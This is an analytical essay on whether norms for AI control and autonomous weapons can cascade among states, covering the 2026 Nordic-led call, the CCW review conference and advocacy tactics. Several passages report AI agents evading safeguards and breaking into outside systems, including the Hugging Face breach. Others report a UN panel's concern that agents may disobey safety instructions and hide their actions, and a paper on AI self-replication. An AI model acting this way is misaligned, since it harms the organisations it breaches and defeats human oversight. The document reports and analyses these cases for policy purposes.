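In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how thresholds produce cascades. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Somebody with a threshold of zero will act alone.

Suppose ten governments have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The government with a threshold of 0 adopts the norm first, which is enough for the government with a threshold of 1 to adopt it too. Those two adopters are enough for the next government, and so on until all ten have adopted. If the second government's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first government would still adopt, but adoption would stop there because every other government would need at least two adopters before it joined.

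In general, if *N* governments have adopted at one step, the number at the next step is the number whose thresholds are *N* or lower. In the first group, this gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and eventually 10. In the second, it gives 0, 1, 1, so adoption stops at one government.

The average threshold is almost the same in the two groups, 4.5 in one and 4.6 in the other. An observer who interviewed the ten governments in each group would find the groups about equally sympathetic to the norm, yet every government in one group adopts it and almost none in the other do. Granovetter argued that one cannot infer what people want from what a crowd ends up doing. The model also explains why no single fraction of states can be the tipping point for every norm. A campaign backed by a third of states will grow if some of the remaining governments were waiting for about that many, and otherwise it will stop there.

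Real governments also care which states have adopted a norm. One might join once any ten states have, while another might wait for the United States, however many others sign. If enough governments are waiting for particular states, a campaign can sign up the rest and then gain no more for years.

Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested tipping points directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members of each group and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both partners typed a name for the face without seeing the other's answer. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Nobody could see what the group as a whole was doing, but after repeated rounds with changing partners, each group settled on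 one name.

The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. They varied the confederates' share of the group from roughly 15 to 35 per cent. Below about 25 per cent, the old name survived. At 25 per cent or more, most of the other participants switched to the new one. In one comparison, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

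This is good evidence that a committed minority can overturn an established convention, and that the change can be abrupt. But the critical share can differ from 25 per cent. In the researchers' model, it rises if people remember more of their past encounters.

The result transfers poorly to states. The participants all counted equally, since each was as likely as anyone else to be somebody's next partner, whereas no other country carries the same weight as the United States. The participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another and only wanted to match, but a government deciding whether to restrain its AI companies may gain most by carrying on while its rivals hold back. The confederates never wavered either, whereas governments lose elections and their successors reverse their policies. The experiment is more like choosing a technical standard for incident reports, where everyone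 benefits from using the same form, than like banning a profitable technology.

### The September call

The statement that Norway and Finland organised in September 2026 is the nearest thing to a count of states on frontier AI. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited other leaders by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, released the text on 21 September, just before the UN General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches.

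The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) starts from the benefits of AI and then warns of serious risks, citing recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards and broke into real systems. AI, it declares, "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Three requests follow, each to a different audience:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model is deployed and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to assess the risks.
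2. Governments and regional organisations should agree on common standards, tell one another about serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

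The third request shows most clearly how the call differs from a ban. A red line would require a company to stop before its model reached the forbidden capability, whereas reaching a threshold under the call leads only to a meeting. The states at that meeting might decide to prohibit something, but the signatories have not promised to do so or said what the thresholds are. The wording is also cautious, since UN members need only "explore" an institution. Although the testing is to be mandatory, the request is addressed to companies and does not commit any government to pass a law.

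Reports made the call sound firmer than it is. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as urging "binding safety measures", a phrase that does not appear in the text. Støre also went further than the text when he argued, in a press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. That could justify slowing AI companies down, but the leaders who signed the call did not endorse any limit on speed.

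There were 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries were Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the Emirates signed instead of their national leaders. The group extended beyond the West but included nobody from Latin America or South Asia.

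By the next day, Stanciuc counted 21 signatory countries, and the call remained open to others. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. In November, France joined Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain in the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts it builds on. The other five governments had all signed that call at its launch, so France was the only new one.

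Britain's position is less clear. On 12 November, its AI minister signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two countries intend to share methods for testing advanced AI and to promote compatible international rules. But the statement creates no legal obligations, does not mention the September call, and covers joint work on military AI.

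### Applying the two tests

Twenty-one countries are 11% of the UN's members. The call would need 44 more to reach one-third and eight more to match the 29 that supported a landmine ban when Canada broke away. The Commission cannot adopt a foreign policy position on behalf of France, which chose not to sign at launch, so von der Leyen's signature does not cover all 27 members of the European Union. Counting them all would bring the total to about 40, or a fifth of all states.

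The more serious difficulty is that signatures on the September call are evidence for a norm that governments should oversee frontier AI, not for specific red lines or a ban on superintelligence. Even if 65 countries signed the call, the number supporting a ban would not change. Petrova's 29 states, by contrast, had come out for an immediate ban on landmines rather than an eventual one.

Which states are critical also depends on the demand. For a ban on developing superintelligence, the United States and China are both critical in the strictest sense. American companies build the most capable models and Chinese companies are not far behind, so either country could defeat the ban by letting its companies carry on.

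Mandatory testing depends on them less. A company that wants customers in Germany, Canada or Australia has to obey the law there, and those governments could require tests before a model goes on sale. A group of rich countries could therefore put part of this norm into practice without Washington. Their rules would not cover models that a company uses only internally in another country, which is a large gap because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.

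Some signatories also matter more than their size suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands some influence over who can train large models. In principle, the Dutch government could make exports of these machines conditional on safety rules. The September call does not ask it to, and doing so would probably provoke a confrontation with the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and buy many of them.

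South Africa also signed, but it is not critical to frontier AI as it was to landmines, when Mandela's government had exceptional moral authority. On AI, the signatory most able to sway others by example would be a state that had something to give up.

### Leading because the great powers refuse

Petrova argues that some norms take off partly *because* great powers oppose them, whereas scholars usually assume that new norms emerge either with great powers' backing or in spite of their opposition. The United States, Russia and China all opposed the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and both gained support very quickly. In her account, middle powers wanted to lead, and activists encouraged them with public praise, which she calls "naming and praising". Shaming holdout governments and imitation among peers mattered less in this early period.

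Canada would be one follower among many in a campaign led by the United States, but if the United States refuses, Canada can lead and get the credit from activists and newspapers. Finnemore and Sikkink had similarly suggested that states insecure about their international standing would embrace new norms most eagerly. They cite Amy Gurowitz's finding that Japan, unsure of its place as a political leader, was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees.

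In Granovetter's terms, a great power's refusal lowers the thresholds of governments that want to be seen as leaders. This would help explain why Petrova finds cascades starting at 15% of states. It also suggests that the effect wears off and later adopters need some other reason to join, because the twentieth government gets much less praise than the second.

The September call fits this account well so far. Canada started the separate talks on landmines, Norway started those on cluster munitions, and both countries are central to the effort on AI. Leaders and their aides told Zeff and colleagues that they saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the technology's risks. Støre contrasted the American president's desire to beat China with the approach of leaders who "step forward" and ask where they can take responsibility. Carney has proposed an international body for "technology stability".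 This does not prove that status was the motive, because leaders who were simply frightened by what AI systems had begun to do would have acted in much the same way. Leaders could also have had both motives.

The argument may not hold for AI, because the treaties Petrova discusses could achieve a good deal without the great powers. Each country that gave up landmines meant fewer mines in the ground and fewer people maimed, and an American refusal reduced those benefits but didn't cancel them. A ban on superintelligence signed by 120 countries with no frontier AI companies would not achieve this kind of partial success.

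They would also give up very little by signing, which weakens the praise. Britain and France gave up weapons that they produced. A government that renounces a technology it cannot build has made no comparable sacrifice, and other governments will know that. The exception is a country that hopes to have its own frontier company. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, so a ban on very large training runs would be a real sacrifice for both governments.

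Middle powers might still use stigma to influence a country that refuses to join. Petrova argues that the two treaties stigmatised the weapons, and a stigma can affect people whose government never signed. Stigma may affect AI companies more easily than armies, because the companies depend on foreign customers and on scientists who can work elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the Paris declaration although the United States did not, and so accepted the principle of independent evaluation and of safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Finnemore and Sikkink's hypotheses cover adoption by states but not by companies. But the companies signed a text that lets them keep building AI, so their signatures don't show whether they would accept one that stopped them.

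Petrova's argument therefore suggests that the demand for human control could plausibly reach a cascade, at least among countries that buy AI from abroad. It gives much less reason to expect one for a ban on superintelligence. It also leaves governments with an awkward choice between leading without the United States and trying to bring it in. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a British deal could include the critical states. But Britain would need US consent, which gives it good reason to keep prohibitions out of the draft.

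## Autonomous weapons and majority support without a treaty

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the best available test of the norm life cycle on AI, because governments have discussed its demand at the UN since 2014 and voted on it every year since 2023. By each of the campaign's current counts, more than a third of states support a treaty. There is still no treaty, and in November 2026 states could not agree even to start negotiating one.

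### The talks since 2013

The parties to the CCW, the treaty under which the Geneva talks are held, first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years and created a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their 2021 review conference, they asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in GGE on LAWS, 2022). Supporters of a treaty had wanted permission to negotiate one. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, complained that the convention had let a few governments hold the majority "hostage". It thought the situation resembled the one that had led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

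Supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Seventy states made a joint statement there in 2022. In 2023, Secretary-General Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called for new law, and Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons that autumn and has passed one every year since.

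| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The totals have barely moved, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The 2024 resolution added informal talks in New York, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The 2025 text called on the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", as summarized in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution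 on autonomous weapons* (2025). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the full Assembly's vote that December. In October 2026 the First Committee urged the CCW's parties to go on to negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots announced the result in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

A government that voted to collect opinions in 2023 and to open negotiations in 2026 has strengthened its support. But more than four-fifths of UN members had already voted yes in 2023, so the totals had almost no room to rise and show a norm cascade.

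The opponents have changed more than the supporters. In 2023 they were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. In 2026 they were Belarus, Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the conference papers. China abstained both times. The United States had neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained on it, so the most powerful state in the talks has moved away from the norm. The life cycle model explains how reluctant states come to accept a norm much better than it explains why a critical state reverses its position.

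Voting for a resolution commits a government to little, so the campaign's monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, also keeps stricter counts. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) listed 130 states that had at some point backed a binding instrument in general. Far fewer had agreed to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft: 46 at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Of the 30 newcomers, 26 joined at a single session in March 2026, where the African Group made a statement on behalf of its members. A bloc statement adds many governments at once, and some of them may not hold the position firmly.

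### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its text on 4 September. All 128 parties accepted it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, though the campaign accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It excludes systems when the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the specific target and the timing. Under the text, responsibility for using autonomous weapons cannot be transferred to a machine. States should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit where, for how long and against what kinds of target they operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible.

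The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had welcomed an earlier draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It later pointed out that the group had restated general principles of the laws of war without agreeing on any prohibition. The final text bans neither autonomous weapons that target people nor unpredictable ones, although a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

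The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide whether to open negotiations. Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties could block that decision. The convention was already functioning poorly. Its annual meeting in 2025 had lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

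States had arrived with different plans. In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. The United States argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a new protocol within about a year and settle remaining disagreements along the way. A third proposal in the conference papers would have allowed two years for a protocol.

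| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

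By the middle of the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but their support did not change the result. The talks ran through Friday night until just before five on Saturday morning, 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. Løvold wrote that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters only that "some countries" had objected to it and that everybody had settled on "elaborate" (quoted in the New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

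Under the new mandate, the expert group must draw up an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is meant to set out which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group must also consider whether that law needs developing. Its 2028 report will recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The mandate therefore leaves open whether there will be any new obligation or any weapon will be forbidden. States also keep their veto, because the group must adopt its report by consensus too.

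Officials and campaigners disagreed about the outcome of the talks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that it could be seen less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

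The wording of the new mandate gives the optimists some support. The 2021 mandate was for "possible measures" and the 2023 mandate was for "a set of elements of an instrument". The group now has to write the instrument itself, and it has two years rather than the three it had under the last mandate. But the parties also told the group to "elaborate, by consensus" in 2021, and the states that objected to a treaty then can object again in 2028.

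### Support well above one-third

The 76 states that would negotiate on the draft text make up 39% of the UN's membership. The 98 at the review conference make up just over half, and the 130 that have supported a binding instrument in general make up about two-thirds. The 163 votes in October come to 84%.

Finnemore and Sikkink offered one-third as a minimum, so none of this refutes them. But the number is much less useful to a campaigner if a norm can have twice that support without leading to a binding rule.

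These tallies may also measure the wrong thing. The twenty countries in the suffrage figures for 1930 had let women vote, but the tallies on autonomous weapons record only support for negotiating or for a treaty of unspecified content. None records how many governments have restricted their own armed forces. A government can sincerely want both negotiations and a treaty while its army keeps buying the weapons. If adopting the norm means accepting limits on one's own forces, the share of states that have adopted it may still be well below one-third.

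Some evidence suggests that states share a weaker norm, that a person must answer for what an autonomous weapon does. All 128 parties, including Russia and the United States, accepted in September that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The American paper also defended autonomous weapons on the grounds that they benefit civilians, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of justification as a sign that a government feels some pressure. States do not yet share the campaign's view that a machine must never select a human being as a target.

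### Why the majority has not prevailed

The critical-state hypothesis offers a simple explanation for the lack of a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the October resolution and China abstained, and a treaty without them would leave out much of the world's work on autonomous weapons. Their positions are not fixed, however. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that the United States moved from scepticism about regulation to voluntary principles under President Biden and has since turned back towards deregulation. China at first backed calls for a treaty, but its proposed prohibitions were so narrow that they excluded much of what armies were already doing.

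Opposition from great powers cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not stop the landmine treaty.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) called the forum's consensus rule the main reason for the lack of progress and named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that had used it to block negotiations. This is plainly right about the events of November, when the conference would very probably have opened negotiations if a majority could have decided. However, a similar rule did not stop the same convention from banning blinding lasers in 1995, when no major power thought those lasers worth a veto.

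The rule also binds only states that choose to stay. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), writing for 44 states, said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". In August 2026 Guterres and the Red Cross said the review conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Japan said in 2024 that it preferred this forum because rules would be effective only if the states with advanced technology took part. A protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. Supporters tolerate the veto largely because they want the states that hold it to join, so the explanation based on the forum depends partly on the explanation based on critical states.

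Rosert and Sauer attribute the trouble to the campaign's own strategy, which followed the landmine campaign even though autonomy is not a type of object that states can list and destroy. Events since 2020 offer a rough test of their advice. The campaign moved towards the frame they recommended, and the expert group eventually agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. As late as December 2025, part of the definition was still in square brackets, and GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". If the wrong frame and a vague object had been the main obstacles, opposition should have softened once both improved, but American opposition hardened.

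The test is rough because the war in Ukraine and a new American administration came in the same years. Part of the criticism also still holds, because states have defined autonomous weapons in general but not the ones to forbid, which is harder. Predictability, for example, comes in degrees, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would need a threshold and a way to test weapons against it.

Bode doubts that the norm starts with diplomats. In work she began with the political scientist Hendrik Huelss, she argues that norms also grow out of what armed forces do. Officers test a system, train with it and come to regard it as normal, usually in secret and long before anyone debates it at the UN. Her main example is air defence. The system identifies a target and recommends firing, and a human operator approves or refuses, sometimes with as little as ten seconds to decide, which is hardly enough time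 to check whether the target is genuine. Yet militaries have treated this arrangement as human control for years, and a treaty that requires "human control" might simply codify it.

This explanation challenges the life cycle more seriously than the others do, because it doesn't require norm entrepreneurs to persuade anyone. It also fits the September text fairly well, since most armies could say that their weapons already have a responsible chain of command. But states can still reject a long-standing practice. Bode herself notes that armies used landmines for decades before states adopted a convention on them. Her team also cannot observe military exercises in Russia or China, so it has to rely on manufacturers' brochures, informal conversations and accidents that become public.

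The earlier weapons bans help decide between these accounts. States agreed to ban blinding lasers by consensus when no great power objected strongly, and they banned landmines and cluster munitions over great-power objections by leaving the consensus forum. On autonomous weapons, great powers are determined to block a treaty, and states have chosen to stay in the consensus forum. This explains the lack of a treaty better than the campaign's framing does. Military practice probably matters more to what an eventual treaty would contain than to why none exists yet.

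### A treaty outside the convention

Supporters could invite willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did in 1996 and Norway did in 2006. They could also go through the General Assembly. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

On numbers alone, the norm life cycle model predicts that such a treaty would spread quickly, because this campaign has more than three times the support that the landmine ban had when Canada broke away. The great powers' refusal would also give middle powers a chance to lead, which Petrova thinks drove the earlier treaties. Austria looks like the most plausible host because it was among the seven states with the fastest timetable, and only Russia spoke more often at the March session.

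The group of 98 would probably shrink outside the convention, however. A government that calls for negotiations in Geneva knows that Russia will block them, so it can please campaigners at home without annoying Washington or changing its procurement plans. Outside the convention, the same government would have to attend, negotiate definitions and sign. Forty-seven countries signed Brazil's most recent joint statement, and between 47 and 98 signatures in a first round seems a reasonable guess. Few of the leading military powers would be among the signatories. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a discouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it even though 122 states voted for it in 2017.

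The treaty's influence on states outside it would depend on stigma, which makes Rosert and Sauer's comparison with landmines relevant again. A norm is harder to enforce by shame when outsiders cannot see the violation. Anyone who finds a mine in a field knows that somebody has used one, but after a drone strike, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target, and the army responsible can always say that a person did.

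Even so, the opponents act as if a treaty would harm their interests. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. As of May 2026, 17 of the convention's 128 parties had not joined its protocol on blinding lasers. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. They may have wanted to avoid a precedent, or to keep their allies free to buy and operate the same weapons. They may also expect that a treaty would embarrass them whether or not they signed it, as the campaign has long claimed.

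The November decision makes an early departure less likely because it keeps a binding protocol formally possible until the expert group reports in 2028. Until then, any government that does not want to choose between the treaty and the great powers can say that the talks are continuing.

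## Four ways advocacy networks apply pressure

Most governments wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons but could not overrule the few that refused. Activists have even less formal power, since they cannot vote at the UN, pass laws or impose sanctions. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink identified four tactics that networks use to influence governments and companies: information, symbolic, leverage and accountability politics. A campaign usually combines several, and all four work best on a target with something to lose, such as a loan, a market or its reputation.

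### Information politics

Information politics means producing credible facts quickly and getting them to people who can act on them. Keck and Sikkink describe the 1970s campaign against the marketing of infant formula in poor countries. Public health researchers had found that improper bottle feeding contributed to malnutrition and death among babies. The British charity War on Want published the findings in a pamphlet, *The Baby Killer*, which a Swiss group translated into German as "Nestlé Kills Babies". Nestlé sued the Swiss group for libel, and the trial gave the activists a large audience. Keck and Sikkink argue that activists have to link technical evidence with testimony, because people rarely demand a new policy until they hear about individual cases.

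On AI, much of the technical evidence comes from two bodies that governments set up. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. Its first full edition, in January 2025, recommended no policies. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, but those that wait for proof may act too late. Campaigners who want early action and opponents who want to wait can therefore both cite the report.

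The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has stronger backing from states. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, 2026). In July the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

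The panel's next publication came faster and was more pointed. During the summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 21 September the panel issued a brief on the breach, unedited, so that national leaders arriving for the General Assembly could have it. The accompanying release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), included the warning that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." The UN's own story, republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), led with the warning, and Chinese state media carried it the same day in Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026).

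The panel's findings are more careful than that line suggests. Its "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that developers' current training methods may produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

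A government that accepts only the first reading can require better containment and testing, as the advocates of human control want. The second reading gives some support to a red line on self-improvement or a ban on superintelligence, but the panel proposed neither. One of its members instead pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as in aviation and medicine. The brief cannot have done much to produce the leaders' call for human control, because the call came out on the same day and its signatories had already agreed on the text.

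Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. The brief did not favour OpenAI, so the charge does little to discredit this particular finding. The charge still matters because a scientific panel can influence people only through its reputation for independence.

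### Witnesses and data

The infant formula campaign could point to sick babies. Nobody has been harmed by a superintelligence, so campaigners who want to ban it rely on expert forecasts, laboratory tests and accidents with weaker systems. The victim of the Hugging Face breach was a technology company, which is unlikely to move the public as much as a dying child does.

Present-day chatbots already have alleged victims. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) lists seven product liability suits that users and their families brought against OpenAI over psychological harm. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges in its own complaint against the company that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children. If a court accepts these claims, they will make a strong case for safer chatbots but a much weaker one against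 building superintelligence, because a company could fix all of these problems while training a far more capable model.

Campaigners who use such testimony may therefore find that the people who gave it want something else. In a chapter of Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's *Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2018), Cecília MacDowell Santos examined cases about violence against women that victims, local groups and international lawyers had jointly brought. Sometimes they learned from one another, and sometimes the alliance broke down because they understood the harm differently. A parent who wants age checks on a chatbot and a researcher who fears human extinction can easily sign the same petition, but they may stop cooperating when a company offers the age checks.

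The other difficulty is access to data. Human rights groups can interview refugees without asking the government that expelled them, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model without its developer's permission. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026) argues that the expertise needed to judge frontier systems comes from building them, so it accumulates inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind every year. Even the paper's account of the Hugging Face breach cites OpenAI's report. Campaigners therefore depend on the companies they target for some of their best evidence, and those companies could decide to publish less.

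Better information can also make a campaign look like a failure. Activists who succeed in exposing abuses leave the impression that abuses are increasing, which Sikkink calls the "information paradox" in her chapter of the 2018 volume. Similarly, an AI company that reports every incident may look more dangerous than a rival that reports none. Mandatory reporting would reduce this disadvantage, which is a good argument for the incident-sharing rules in the leaders' September call, whether or not one supports a ban.

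### Symbolic politics

In symbolic politics, activists use events, stories or comparisons to explain a problem to people who have no direct experience of it. Keck and Sikkink point to the 1973 military coup in Chile. Many foreigners had regarded Chile as a model of democracy in Latin America, so the coup suggested to them that the same could happen anywhere. The coup helped build the human rights movement, even though other governments in the region were also killing their opponents.

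AI campaigners have no symbolic event like the 1973 coup in Chile, and their main symbol is nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The comparison lets a minister who knows nothing about machine learning grasp roughly how serious the signatories think the danger is. It also suggests remedies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that rivals can agree on binding rules, and proposes an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

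But governments can also take the nuclear age to show that a great power must not come second. Five states built the bomb before they agreed to stop others from doing so, and they kept theirs. An official who takes the comparison seriously might conclude that the United States or China should build superintelligence first and negotiate afterwards. The organisers' other examples have similar problems. When a reader objected that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, one organiser replied that the team knew about this and that the Call mentions enforcement and verification for that reason.

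Campaigners also like single-sentence statements because newspapers can print them in full. With little text to discuss, reporters concentrate on who signed, and a list that includes both Prince Harry and Steve Bannon becomes a symbol of agreement across politics. The Global Call is longer but relied on the same effect. Its organisers counted 300 media mentions, including reports by the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, and Bengio presented the Call to the UN Security Council in the week of its launch. The Call succeeded in getting attention, but it is unclear from this how many readers or diplomats changed their minds.

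The phrase "red line" is a symbol too, borrowed from the language of deterrence. A state that draws one warns an opponent of consequences for crossing it. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. The Syrian government used sarin a year later, and Obama accepted a Russian-backed deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile rather than order air strikes. Many critics remember the episode as an empty threat, even though the deal led to the destruction of a large arsenal.

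The AI version risks the same fate. In December 2024, nine months before the Global Call, researchers published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. A contributor to the discussion of the Call's launch replied that the paper proved the point only in principle, since systems could not yet spread at full scale across the internet. Either way, no government had drawn the line, so nothing happened when researchers announced that AI had crossed it. The term attracts diplomats because it sounds firm, and it will sound less firm each time an announced crossing has no consequences.

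### Leverage politics

Networks gain leverage by enlisting someone more powerful than themselves. Keck and Sikkink distinguish material leverage, which links an issue to money, goods or other benefits, from moral leverage, which exposes the target to others' disapproval. Argentina in the late 1970s is an example of material leverage. Activists documented the military government's kidnappings and murders and took the evidence to Washington. In 1978 the United States held up export financing for an Argentine power project, and the generals agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in return for the release of the financing.

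For AI companies, the equivalent of the export financing would be customers, permits or protection from lawsuits. Three days after the September call, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. His list is far more concrete than the one-sentence statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, which he heads. The Global Call's organisers also suggested that governments buy AI only from companies that accept common risk thresholds.

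Middle powers could use procurement and market exclusion without waiting for a treaty, but so far this leverage is mostly potential. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, but legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

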